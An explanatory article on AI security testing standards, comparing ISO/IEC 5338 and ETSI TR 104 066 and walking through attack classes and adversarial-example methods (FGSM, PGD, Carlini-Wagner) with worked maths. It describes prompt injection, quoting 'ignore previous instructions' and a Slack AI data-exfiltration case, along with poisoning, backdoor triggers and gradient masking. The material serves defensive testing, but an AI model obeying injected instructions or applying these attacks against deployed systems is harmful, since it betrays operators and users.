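# Testing the security of AI systems: what ISO/IEC 5338, the ETSI security testing report and later standards cover

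## What AI security testing is, and what the two documents are

AI security testing means attacking an AI system under controlled conditions to find out whether someone hostile could do the same. Testers of ordinary software have long worked this way, and they can follow an agreed method for much of that work. As of December 2026, several standards bodies have published parts of a method for testing AI systems, but no standard combines them.

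Both documents have been published, though accounts of the subject often still describe them as drafts that will fill the gap. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write worldwide computing standards together, published ISO/IEC 5338 in December 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023). It concerns how an organisation runs an AI system from conception to retirement. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) gave its text on security testing the working number GR SAI 003, then published it in July 2024 as TR 104 066, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024).

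### Attacks and accidents

Someone labelling photographs for a model's training data, the examples from which it learns, might label a dog as a wolf by accident or as sabotage. The example of the mislabelled dog comes from *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Accidental errors are scattered through the data, so a developer can estimate how many there are by checking a sample. A saboteur chooses errors that do the most damage and that a sample is likely to miss. An attacker can also choose the inputs to a trained model, so a model that is right 99 times in 100 on everyday inputs may fail nearly every time for someone who searches for its failures.

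Bezombes and colleagues use "AI security" in a narrow sense, to mean protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system and its data. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read what they should not, integrity means that they cannot alter the system, its data or its behaviour, and availability means that the system keeps working. Safety is a separate matter, but the two overlap. ETSI gives the example of an attack that disables a safety measure, which turns a security flaw into a physical danger.

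Four classes of attack recur throughout the literature. One is poisoning, which means tampering with training data or a pre-trained model to change the model's later behaviour. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data and label them "speed limit". A car's vision model trained on them could then misread any stop sign with such a sticker. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), the US standards institute NIST uses a broader definition that also includes placing crafted samples in the data that a finished system uses while it runs.

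An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong output, without changing the training data. The alteration is usually a perturbation, a change with no meaning to a human, such as faint noise over an image. With such noise added, a model may misclassify an image of a stop sign that a driver would still recognize.

In an extraction attack, the attacker takes information from an AI system. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed language models, lists the targets as training data, the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). For example, a competitor could send many thousands of queries to a paid credit-scoring service, record the answers and train a copy on them. Attackers can also use extraction to prepare other attacks. ETSI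 defines a "substitute model" as one that an adversary builds to do the same task as the target, in order to craft adversarial examples on it. Some of those examples will also fool the original, so keeping a model's internals secret protects it less than it may seem.

Prompt injection is specific to systems built on language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. *AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for evaluating AI security, describes the classic form, where a user adds "ignore previous instructions" to an otherwise ordinary request. In the indirect form, the instructions are in a web page, email or message that the system reads for someone other than the attacker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, cites a case from 20 August 2024 in which the security firm PromptArmor used indirect injection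 to get data out of Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat program Slack.

*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) argues that defences and benchmarks treat prompt injection as a uniform threat, although the danger of an injection depends on what the user has authorised the system to do and on the surrounding context. For example, an instruction to forward a file is harmless if the system cannot send mail. This matters for any future standard because, if the paper is right, a tester cannot apply a result from one deployment to another without checking that the circumstances match.

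These classes overlap, and they leave out some attacks. For example, none of them covers attacks on availability that flood a model with requests that take a lot of computation until it stops responding.

### Where testing enters a risk assessment

Organisations usually test a system to find out whether it is fit to deploy, and they usually do so as part of a risk assessment. Assessors typically list what is worth protecting and who might attack it, work out how an attack could happen, and estimate how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do. They then compare the result with what the organisation or its customers will tolerate, or what the law allows, and decide whether to fix the weakness, limit the system's use or accept the risk. After a fix, they repeat the assessment.

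Testing can contribute at several of these points: it can reveal a weakness that nobody had listed, and a repeated test can show whether a fix worked. Its most direct contribution is to the estimate of likelihood, and there it supplies only a part. In the simplest form,

expected harm in a year = attempts in a year × share of attempts that succeed × harm per success.

Suppose a tester alters 1,000 images of road signs and the model misreads 120 of them. The middle term is then 12% for an attacker with about the tester's skill and access. The test doesn't measure the other two terms, because the number of people who will try depends on criminals and their motives, and the harm from a misread sign depends on whether the car also checks a map.

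Risk assessment also informs testing. In risk-based testing, the assessment comes first, and the tester spends most effort where the likely harm is greatest. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* recommends this approach for machine learning in its account of TR 103 910, a sister report that the German research institute helped to write. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has a work item called *Security Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Technology in ICT*. Its summary describes such evaluation as a crucial step in risk management and notes that no unified standards for it exist.

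### Which documents can set requirements

Many publications from standards bodies contain no requirements, but people tend to call all of them "standards". This causes most of the confusion about the two documents.

A requirement is a criterion that a user must meet to claim conformity with a standard. ISO tells its drafters to mark requirements with "shall", recommendations with "should" and permissions with "may". Text that sets requirements is called normative, and text that only explains or advises is called informative. Following a standard, even its normative text, is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

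ETSI publishes several types of document, which differ in authority. The table follows the descriptions in ETSI's *Understanding standards* and its *Skeletons* page of templates for drafters.

| ETSI document | Who approves it | Can it set requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Group Report (GR) | An Industry Specification Group | No |
| Technical Report (TR) | The technical committee that drafted it | No |
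| Group Specification (GS) | An Industry Specification Group | Yes |
| Technical Specification (TS) | The technical committee that drafted it | Yes |
| European Standard (EN) | Europe's national standards organisations | Yes |

ETSI directs work on emerging technologies into technical specifications until the provisions are "stable", and may then convert a specification into a European Standard. It has done this with one AI document, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The document appeared in April 2025 as TS 104 223, and ETSI's *TC SAI* page has a January 2026 announcement of its successor, EN 304 223. Some European Standards also become harmonised standards, which ETSI writes at the European Commission's request and which have a special role in EU law.

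The ISO/IEC labels, by contrast, mark successive stages of one text, and only the end product is a standard. Under the current procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026), a working group first writes a working draft. The committee draft (CD) then goes to the national standards bodies for at least eight weeks of comment. The enquiry draft, which ISO calls a Draft International Standard (DIS), then has a twelve-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The Final Draft International Standard (FDIS) has a six-week vote with the same thresholds, and technical changes are no longer possible at that stage. A DIS that passes without technical changes can skip the FDIS and be published directly. A project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months lapses, unless the committee obtains an extension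 of up to a year.

ISO and IEC also publish technical specifications, which may contain normative provisions, and technical reports, which ISO describes as meant to inform. A technical report therefore never contains requirements, even when it is finished. A draft international standard (DIS) may contain them, but nobody can claim to meet them yet.

### What became of the two drafts

The timeline for ISO/IEC 5338 on the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue, begins on 19 August 2020. The enquiry draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), followed in October 2022. A preview of the final draft (FDIS), dated 21 August 2023, still carried a warning that readers could not call it an International Standard. ISO/IEC published the standard on 20 December 2023, and it is now at stage 60.60, ISO's code for a published standard. Some listings are out of date, and the StandICT.eu repository still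 shows ISO/IEC 5338 as an FDIS "under development".

ISO/IEC 5338 is a full standard and can set requirements. Its 39 pages cover how work is organised, and define processes such as risk management, data engineering, verification and validation. Its table of contents lists no process devoted to security testing.

ETSI's Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) agreed to start work on "Security Testing of AI" at its first meeting, on 23 October 2019. In December it described the plan in a letter to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops the internet's technical protocols. ETSI (2019) said the aim was to produce guidelines for security testing of AI, both for systems that learn from data and for "symbolic" systems that work from explicit rules. The guidelines would cover testing approaches, test data, ways of deciding a verdict, measures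 of whether testing was sufficient, and test goals for each security attribute. The threats to test for would come from "AI Threat Ontology", a companion document on what counts as a threat to AI.

The group published the companion documents but not number 003, the report on security testing. It finished number 004, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), in December 2020. Number 002, on the data supply chain, followed in August 2021, and number 001, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022), in January 2022. The group has since closed, and its unfinished work passed to a new technical committee, TC SAI, in December 2023. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* lists security testing as part of that work and does not include 003 among the four group reports published that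 year.

*Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (Cadzow, 2024), a set of slides by the committee's chair from February 2024, lists the "finalisation of draft GR SAI-003 as an ETSI TR" among the committee's next tasks. ETSI completed that TR, number 104 066, on 10 July 2024. So the document was still a draft when the group that could have issued it as a group report no longer existed, and ETSI's pages show no published GR SAI 003. Searching by number can also mislead, because the new committee started its own numbering. In another set of slides on the committee's work (ETSI, 2024), work item "DTR/SAI-003" is a report on collaborative AI.

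The change from GR to TR made little difference to the document's standing, because both types are purely informative. Its scope, however, narrowed between 2019 and 2024. TR 104 066 covers only components based on machine learning, not symbolic systems, and excludes tests of how a component behaves within a larger system. The list of topics no longer includes test data or test goals. The 43 references do not include the threat ontology, and the newest dates from June 2021, well before chatbots made prompt injection a common worry. The report catalogues techniques and measures for one part of AI security testing. It may still be the most detailed text on the subject that a standards body had produced by 2024, but it contains no requirements for a tester to conform to.

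### What a complete testing standard would need

A standard would need at least seven parts for two laboratories to test the same system and reach the same conclusion. The road-sign model can illustrate them.

1. A scope and a threat model. The scope fixes what is under test, whether the vision model alone or the whole car. The threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Someone with a copy of the model's parameters is a far stronger opponent than someone with a roll of stickers.
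2. Techniques for producing attacks, in enough detail that another tester could repeat them.
3. A test oracle, meaning whatever decides whether a single test case passed or failed. For a stop sign this is easy, since everyone knows the right answer. For a chatbot's reply to a medical question it is not.
4. A test adequacy criterion, which measures whether there has been enough testing. Without one, a laboratory that stops after ten harmless attempts can report a clean result.
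5. An acceptance criterion: the result the system must reach to count as secure enough, for instance that no more than 1% of attacks of a stated strength succeed. TR 104 066 describes measures of robustness that could tell a tester when to stop, but only together with a goal that somebody else has set beforehand.
6. A link to risk, so that the 1% means something in terms of likelihood and harm for this particular use.
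7. A procedure for conformity assessment, by which the maker shows a customer or a regulator that the system meets the standard.

The acceptance criterion is probably the hardest part to write. According to ETSI's guide for drafters, which Cadzow quotes, a requirement should be unambiguous, complete and testable, with "clear and obvious means" of demonstrating compliance. "The model shall resist adversarial examples" meets none of these conditions. A figure such as 1% is better, provided the standard also specifies the attacks, the attacker's knowledge and the number of attempts. Each of those choices can become outdated when someone invents a better attack.

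ISO does not allow a standard that sets technical requirements to also set requirements for assessing conformity, which must go in a separate document. Nor does it allow a standard to require that an independent laboratory do the assessment, because makers and customers must be free to do it themselves. A complete ISO method would therefore need at least two documents, and someone else, most likely a legislator or a large buyer, would have to decide whether a maker may do its own assessment.

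## What ISO/IEC 5338 asks of a developer

A developer who follows ISO/IEC 5338 carries out a set of processes and keeps records of them. Nearly all of these come from two older standards that are not specific to AI. Security comes up in several places, mostly as something the developer should consider.

### Thirty old processes and three new ones

One of the older standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, covers all kinds of systems, whether they consist of hardware, software, people or all three. Its current edition is ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), published jointly with IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. The other, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, covers software. The two share a process model and most of their activities and tasks. The systems standard lets its users choose their development methods and techniques, and ISO/IEC 5338 likewise prescribes no particular life cycle.

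Each process has a purpose, a list of outcomes, and the activities and tasks that lead to them. The purpose of verification, for example, is to provide objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements.

ISO/IEC 5338 takes over all thirty of the older processes and adds three. It calls a process "generic" if it is identical to the older version. Integration, in which the developer joins the parts of a system together, is generic. A "modified" process keeps the older text and gains remarks on AI. The three "AI-specific" processes are new:

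- Knowledge acquisition means gathering what experts, publications and data can reveal about the problem. In a system that works from explicit rules, this knowledge becomes the model. In machine learning, it guides the choice of data.
- AI data engineering covers collecting, labelling, checking, documenting and preparing the data that the developer uses to train and test a model.
- Continuous validation means checking, after release, that the model still performs satisfactorily.

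ISO/IEC 5338 treats model training as part of the existing implementation process rather than as a separate one, according to the standard's lead author, van der Veer (2024), in *ISO 5338 AI systems standard*.

To claim conformity, a developer must implement every process, activity and task in the standard, or justify and document the omission of any that are irrelevant. The AI-specific text is mostly binding in the three new processes, which begin with "The project shall implement the following activities". It is mostly advisory elsewhere, with exceptions such as implementation and maintenance. In the modified processes, remarks on AI usually begin with a statement that there are no additional activities or tasks, and then list points that organisations "should consider".

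### The clauses that touch security

Definitions from the older standards also apply. ISO defines security in the systems standard as "protection against intentional subversion or forced failure", which concerns attackers. The table shows where the AI-specific text of ISO/IEC 5338 relates to that kind of protection and how binding that text is.

| Clause | What it contains | Force |
|---|---|---|
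| 6.3.4 Risk management | Refer to ISO/IEC 23894, and consider other risk standards if the product has security objectives | should |
| 6.3.4 Risk management | Keep an audit trail if the system relates to safety; include an audit strategy in development | shall |
| 6.4.3 System requirements | Consider four kinds of security requirement | should |
| 6.4.8 AI data engineering | Analyse data quality, document where data came from, protect sensitive data | shall |
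| 6.4.8 AI data engineering | Poisoning as a risk to data quality | description only |
| 6.4.11 Verification | Verify models statistically | should |
| 6.4.14 Continuous validation | Monitor the model's inputs and performance for change | shall |
| 6.4.17 Disposal | Extend disposal to data, which can pose security risks | should |

The fullest list of attacks is in clause 6.4.3. It applies where the use of AI gives attackers something new to attack, and it contains four typical requirements:

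- securing training and test data, including protection against poisoning;
- protecting against input manipulation, for which the example is a spam email that a filter classifies as "not spam";
- protecting against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive training data from the model;
- protecting against model theft, in which an attacker copies the behaviour of a model that is someone's intellectual property.

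Adversarial examples are a form of input manipulation, while model inversion and model theft are both extraction attacks.

The same clause gives an example of a performance requirement, which is that the model can tell a cat from a dog in 90% of cases in daytime photographs that show the entire animal. A tester could check this because it has a figure and a range of inputs. The security items have neither, so the developer has to supply the threat model and the acceptance criterion before anyone can test them.

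The list was also short for its time. Two months after the standard was published, van der Veer (2024) listed seven threats that arise just from using a model, in a set of slides titled *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*. The seven included prompt injection, denial of service and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). ISO/IEC 5338 names none of these three, but it introduces its list with the word "typically", so a developer is free to add them.

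Clause 6.4.8, on data engineering, is more binding. It requires the developer to analyse the quality of the data, and the text on data quality mentions poisoning as a risk but does not require any action against it. The clause does not explain how to look for poisoned data, and a developer could argue that checks for missing values and bias satisfy the requirement. The mislabelled dog in the ENISA study shows that such checks may find accidental errors but miss deliberate poisoning.

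The clause also requires documenting the data's origin and history, which is probably more useful against poisoning. With this record, a developer can trace an error back to its source and identify every product version that used data from a bad source. If a supplier of labelled road sign images turns out to have sold sabotaged ones, the developer can find out which models to withdraw.

Clause 6.4.16, on maintenance, does not mention attackers. It provides for continuous training, in which a model keeps learning from the data it receives in use. Anyone who can send data to such a model can try to poison it. For example, a spammer could open many accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam".

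### Risk management without a security standard

A developer who conforms to ISO/IEC 5338 has to manage risk, because the standard makes the older standards' risk management tasks mandatory ("shall"). For risks specific to AI, clause 6.3.4 recommends ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management. According to the clause, that guide is not meant for the specific management of risk where a product has objectives such as safety and security, and organisations with such objectives should also consider "applicable risk management International Standards".

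The clause names two further documents, both about safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and ISO 14971 on medical devices. It names no standard for security risk, and none of the 26 entries in the bibliography is an information security standard. The developer of a fraud detector, for example, would have to find a security standard elsewhere.

Experienced companies could probably fill this gap themselves. ISO describes the systems standard as compatible with the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security, which includes a standard on security risk, ISO/IEC 27005. But that standard does not mention threats specific to AI, according to OWASP's *General controls*, part of an AI security guide from a non-profit organisation for software security. OWASP also notes that ISO/IEC 23894 refers to ISO/IEC 24028 for AI security threats. It considers ISO/IEC 24028 less comprehensive than ATLAS,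 a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US non-profit MITRE, or its own guide, which it has an interest in recommending. A developer who starts from ISO/IEC 5338 therefore has to go through two more documents to reach a list of threats, and may then need a more comprehensive one.

Some advice in clause 6.3.4 would help against attackers, even though its examples are about accidents. The clause suggests setting fixed limits on what a system may do, such as preventing an automated climate control from heating to dangerous temperatures. A limit outside the model still holds when an attacker has manipulated the model. The clause also mentions "sufficient test case coverage" as a way to reduce the risk of harm, but gives no measure of what is sufficient.

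The "shall" statements in the clause concern records. For a safety-related system, the organisation must have an audit trail that covers the data's origin, risk analysis and decisions. Development must also include an audit strategy, such as storing past decisions with a reference to the model that made them. These records don't make an attack less likely to succeed, but an investigator could use them afterwards to work out which model the attacker fooled and when.

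### Average performance and the worst case

Programmers write ordinary software to behave exactly as defined, but a model can only approximate the desired behaviour. Clause 6.4.11 of the standard therefore recommends that developers verify a model statistically before release, by running it on inputs with known right answers and measuring how often it is correct. They use "validation data" to choose among candidate models and "test data" to decide whether the chosen one performs well enough.

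This method measures average performance, while an attacker looks for the inputs the model handles worst. The spam filter from clause 6.4.3, with invented figures, can illustrate the difference.

Suppose a mail provider tests its filter on 10,000 messages held out of training, half of them spam. The filter classifies 9,900 correctly, so its accuracy is 99%. It lets through 50 of the 5,000 spam messages, or 1%. The sample is large enough that the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on mail of this kind is narrow, from 98.8% to 99.2%.

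A spammer now opens an account with the same provider and sends draft messages to it. When a draft lands in the spam folder, the spammer changes some words, adds a paragraph from a genuine newsletter and tries again. If each version had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 500 versions succeeds would be

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

Versions of one message are not independent, so the true number of attempts could be higher or lower. But the spammer also learns from each failure, unlike someone guessing blindly. Once a version gets through, the spammer sends it to a million customers, and every copy arrives if the filter treats identical messages alike. The spammer tunes the next campaign the same way, and the filter fails on every tuned message while its accuracy on the held-out mail is still 99%.

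The two quantities can be written side by side. Let x be a spam message and A(x) the set of all versions of it that the spammer could send instead, including x itself. Then

average error = P(the filter passes x)

worst-case error = P(the filter passes at least one version in A(x)).

The worst-case error cannot be lower than the average error, because A(x) includes the original message, but it can be much higher. An average error of 1% is compatible with a worst-case error anywhere from 1% to 100%. Testing on a million held-out messages would shrink the margin around the 99% to about 0.02 percentage points, but the provider would know no more about tuned messages.

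Developers can also test on data from a different source, which the standard describes as the better check on whether a model generalises. Clause 6.4.8 gives the example of a model that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to detect snow, because all the wolf pictures in its training data were taken in winter. Test pictures from elsewhere would have exposed this flaw, which an attacker could have exploited, so the advice has some value for security. But a mail filter tested on mail from a second provider still hasn't been tested on messages written to beat it.

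The clause does not prohibit a developer from adding known attacks to the test data, and the text mentions robustness alongside correctness. However, a fixed collection of attacks soon becomes outdated. The message that gets past a filter depends on that filter, so a tester has to search for it after training and again after each retraining.

Code review, the clause's other approach, is even less useful here. The developer can review the code that prepares the data or trains the model, but the model's behaviour depends on its parameters. ISO/IEC 5338 acknowledges that it is typically very difficult to assess a machine learning model's correctness by reading it. A reviewer would be unlikely to notice that poisoned data had taught a vision model to misread stop signs with a yellow sticker.

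ISO/IEC 5338 can also be read more generously, as requiring a security test indirectly. Verification has to produce evidence that the system fulfils its specified requirements. If the developer has specified protection against input manipulation, accuracy on ordinary mail is not evidence of that protection, so the developer must find other evidence. This reading seems right, but it applies only if the developer has specified that protection, which clause 6.4.3 recommends but does not require. The standard also offers no method for producing the evidence.

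### Monitoring after release

ISO/IEC 5338 requires continuous validation, which could reveal attacks that verification missed. Under clause 6.4.14, the developer must monitor for data drift, in which the inputs come to differ from the training data, and for concept drift, in which the right answers change. A spam filter would face data drift if mail about a new product began to arrive, and concept drift if customers came to regard newsletters as spam. The developer must also decide how often to check and whether to retrain when something has changed, and must apply any output limits it has defined. The results go into a log.

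The clause does not mention attacks. OWASP regards continuous validation as an effective way to detect lasting changes in a model, such as those from poisoning, if attackers cannot also alter the test data. OWASP does not consider it a strong defence against manipulated inputs, and warns that it can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model with the stickered stop sign backdoor passes every check in which no sign has a sticker.

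A large spam campaign might show up as data drift, because a million similar messages would change the mix of incoming mail. A single tuned message to a company's accountant would not, because the filter would record it as ordinary mail and the daily totals would look the same.

The clause also includes monitoring any other requirements that are likely to change over time, which could still cover security. Its examples are execution time, transparency and fairness. Resistance to attack also changes over time as attackers improve, so a developer who had set a requirement for it would have good reason to monitor it too.

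### The case for the standard

ISO/IEC 5338 deals with a more basic problem than adversarial testing. In his slides, van der Veer describes AI systems that data scientists build in the lab, with no test code, no documentation and a lack of security. At a company that builds systems this way, a security tester might be unable to find out which model is in use or which data trained it. Any weakness the tester found could return at the next retraining, because nobody would have recorded it.

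ISO/IEC 5338 improves on this by placing security work at specific points, from the requirements through verification to monitoring and disposal, and by making developers record much of what a tester would need. Van der Veer also argues that it clarifies who owns the data, the models, the decisions to deploy and the monitoring. He is not neutral, because he works for the Software Improvement Group, a consultancy that offers assessments and coaching based on the standard. The text only partly supports his claim about ownership. It divides the work into processes to which a manager can assign people, and it recommends considering the skills of new roles such as data scientists, but it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for attacking the model.

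The best argument for the standard may be that a testing method can be attached to it, and there is a precedent. Ross, Winstead and McEvilley (2022), in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, a NIST publication, wrote a security supplement to the systems standard on which ISO/IEC 5338 builds. It has a section for each of the older processes, including verification. A supplement for AI could work in the same way. For the spam filter, it might contain the following:

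- Under system requirements (6.4.3), the provider sets a target, for instance that no more than 5% of spam messages get through after an attacker has tried 500 versions of each.
- Under data engineering (6.4.8), it records which mail it used for training and who labelled it.
- Under verification (6.4.11), testers play the spammer, with the stated number of attempts, and report the share of messages that got through.
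- Under continuous validation (6.4.14), they repeat the attack after each retraining and enter the result in the log.

Attacks change much faster than the steps people follow to build software. If the method is kept in a separate supplement, a committee could revise it every year without changing the life cycle standard.

But conformity with ISO/IEC 5338 is weak evidence of security until a developer adopts such a method. OWASP, whose AI guide van der Veer founded, lists the standard under general software development practice and not in its section on secure development. Two mail providers could probably both conform to the standard even if one had spent months attacking its own filter and the other had only measured accuracy on old mail.

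## How the ETSI report generates attacks for testing

ETSI TR 104 066 describes methods for attacking a finished model, which ISO/IEC 5338 does not provide. Clause 4 of the report covers ways to produce test cases, which for a machine learning component are inputs that might make the model fail, such as images or messages. The report takes three methods from ordinary software testing and compares 20 more from research on adversarial examples. It explains how each method works but leaves the choice to the tester.

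### Methods from ordinary software testing

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it fail. In coverage-guided fuzzing, if an altered input makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, the tool keeps that input and alters it further. This method doesn't carry over directly to a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every image. ETSI describes an adaptation by Odena and Goodfellow, in which the tool adds random noise to existing images and keeps a noisy image if the network's response is unlike any earlier one.

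Metamorphic testing helps when the tester doesn't know the right answer for a new input but does know how two answers should relate. ETSI's example is the sine function, for which

sin x = sin(x + 2π)

|sin x| = |sin(x + π)|.

A tester who doesn't know the value of sin 1.3 can still test a program that computes sines by running it on 1.3 and on 1.3 + 2π. If the results differ by more than a rounding error, the program has a bug. For the road-sign model, one such relation might be that slightly dimming a photograph should not change the model's output. ETSI warns that these relations are usually specific to the problem and can be hard to find in complex cases.

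Differential testing compares the system with another that does the same job. The tester runs random inputs through both and investigates those that produce different outputs. Pei and colleagues adapted this to deep learning by using the internals of both networks to search deliberately for such inputs.

These methods can all find security flaws. But a tool that adds random noise imitates an attacker poorly, because an attacker chooses the noise. Most of clause 4 is about how to choose it.

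### Measuring how far an input has moved

A tester who could change anything would always succeed, for instance by replacing the stop sign with a picture of a speed limit. The test therefore needs a limit on the change, and a distance to measure it with. ETSI uses three distances. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them for images as follows:

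- L0 is the number of pixels that differ between the original and the altered image.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance. To compute it, square each difference, add the squares and take the square root.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value.

Suppose an attacker changes three grey pixels by −0.05, +0.05 and −0.05, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The L0 distance is 3, the L2 distance is √(3 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.087, and the L∞ distance is 0.05.

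The choice of distance determines which attacks count as small. A yellow sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so its L0 distance is small and its L∞ distance is large. Faint noise over the whole image has a large L0 distance and a small L∞ distance. A laboratory that tests only with an L∞ limit could therefore pass a model that a sticker would fool.

ETSI treats a short distance between the original and altered inputs as one sign of a powerful attack, because a person is less likely to notice the change. Carlini and Wagner caution that no distance measure perfectly reflects what people see. Rotating a photograph of a road sign by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, but a driver still reads the same sign. ETSI lists rotation as an attack and enters "n/a" for its distance.

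### The fast gradient sign method

Many of the techniques use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the model's parameters and lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

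Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y its correct class, ∇L the gradient of the loss, and ε the size of the change. The attack changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, so the L∞ distance from the original image is ε. A tester who wants a particular wrong answer uses the loss for that answer and subtracts the change instead of adding it.

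A classifier with only three features shows how this works. It computes the score

2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 0.1

and reports a stop sign if the score is positive. For the input (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), the score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the answer is "stop sign". To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first and third features, which have positive weights, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. With a shift of 0.05 the input becomes (0.15, 0.55, 0.05), and the score is

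0.3 − 0.55 + 0.15 − 0.1 = −0.2.

The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3, which flips the class. Any shift above 0.1/6, or about 0.017, would also flip it.

That figure is the smallest successful change in L∞. An attacker who can change only one feature would pick the third, which has the largest weight, and would have to move it by 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033. The smallest successful change in L2 has length 0.1/√14 ≈ 0.027 and moves each feature in proportion to its weight.

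Random noise becomes less effective relative to a chosen perturbation as the number of features grows. In the three-feature example, moving each feature by 0.05 in a random direction flips the class in three of the eight possible combinations, though one only just, with a score of exactly 0. If a linear classifier has n features with weights of similar size, the worst-case shift in its score grows in proportion to n, while the typical random shift grows only in proportion to √n. Carlini and Wagner attacked a model that takes photographs of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers. For a linear classifier of that size, a chosen perturbation would move the score about 500 times as far as typical random noise with the same L∞ limit.

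For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change within its limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. ETSI says that ε should be small enough that the change goes undetected, and mentions 0.25 as a value these researchers used. But 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, which anyone would notice. The researchers justified this value by saying that people can still read the digits.

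Deep networks are not linear, so FGSM's single step can miss adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly near any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and contradicted it, finding more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM still fools many networks, whatever the explanation, but a network may withstand it only because non-linearity makes the single step miss, and so may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

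### More steps and a full search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones and recalculates the gradient after each:

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. The "clip" operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The search begins at a random point within this limit, and testers often repeat it from several points in case one run gets stuck. ETSI calls the version without a random start the "basic iterative method".

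Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the extra steps matter. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, to resist attacks that changed images by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Each step needs a fresh gradient, so 20 steps take roughly 20 times as much computation as FGSM. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points compared with 20-step PGD.

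The error can be much larger. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can make any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could have been that robust.

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the most damage within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes the damage, usually a chosen wrong class, and looks for the smallest change that causes it:

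minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ).

Here δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ is its size in the chosen distance. The function f is zero or less exactly when the model gives the wrong class the attacker wants. In the version Carlini and Wagner preferred, f compares the model's raw score for that class with the highest raw score among the others. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the attack stays close to the original image and fails. If c is too large, the attack changes the image more than it needs to. The tester therefore searches for the smallest c that works. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of f, they ran 20 rounds of this search for each image, with 10,000 steps each.

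They then compared methods on a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using randomly chosen wrong classes as targets. FGSM reached the target for 2% of images, and its iterative version for 99%, with an average L∞ change of 0.01. Their own attack succeeded every time, with an average change of 0.006. It was about ten times slower than the iterative method, but no attack took longer than a few minutes per image. That time hardly matters to a criminal altering one stop sign, but a laboratory testing 10,000 images at three minutes each on one machine would need about three weeks.

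Sometimes only a slower attack gives a true result. Carlini and Wagner developed theirs to examine defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. They found that distillation made the model's raw scores about a hundred times larger. This made the gradient of the usual loss so small that the computer rounded it to zero, leaving older attacks with no gradient to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the raw scores, succeeded on every image.

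ETSI adds that the Carlini-Wagner attack always finds an adversarial example, because it does not limit the size of the change. The success rate alone is therefore meaningless. A tester who uses this attack has to report how large the changes were, or count only examples with changes below a stated size.

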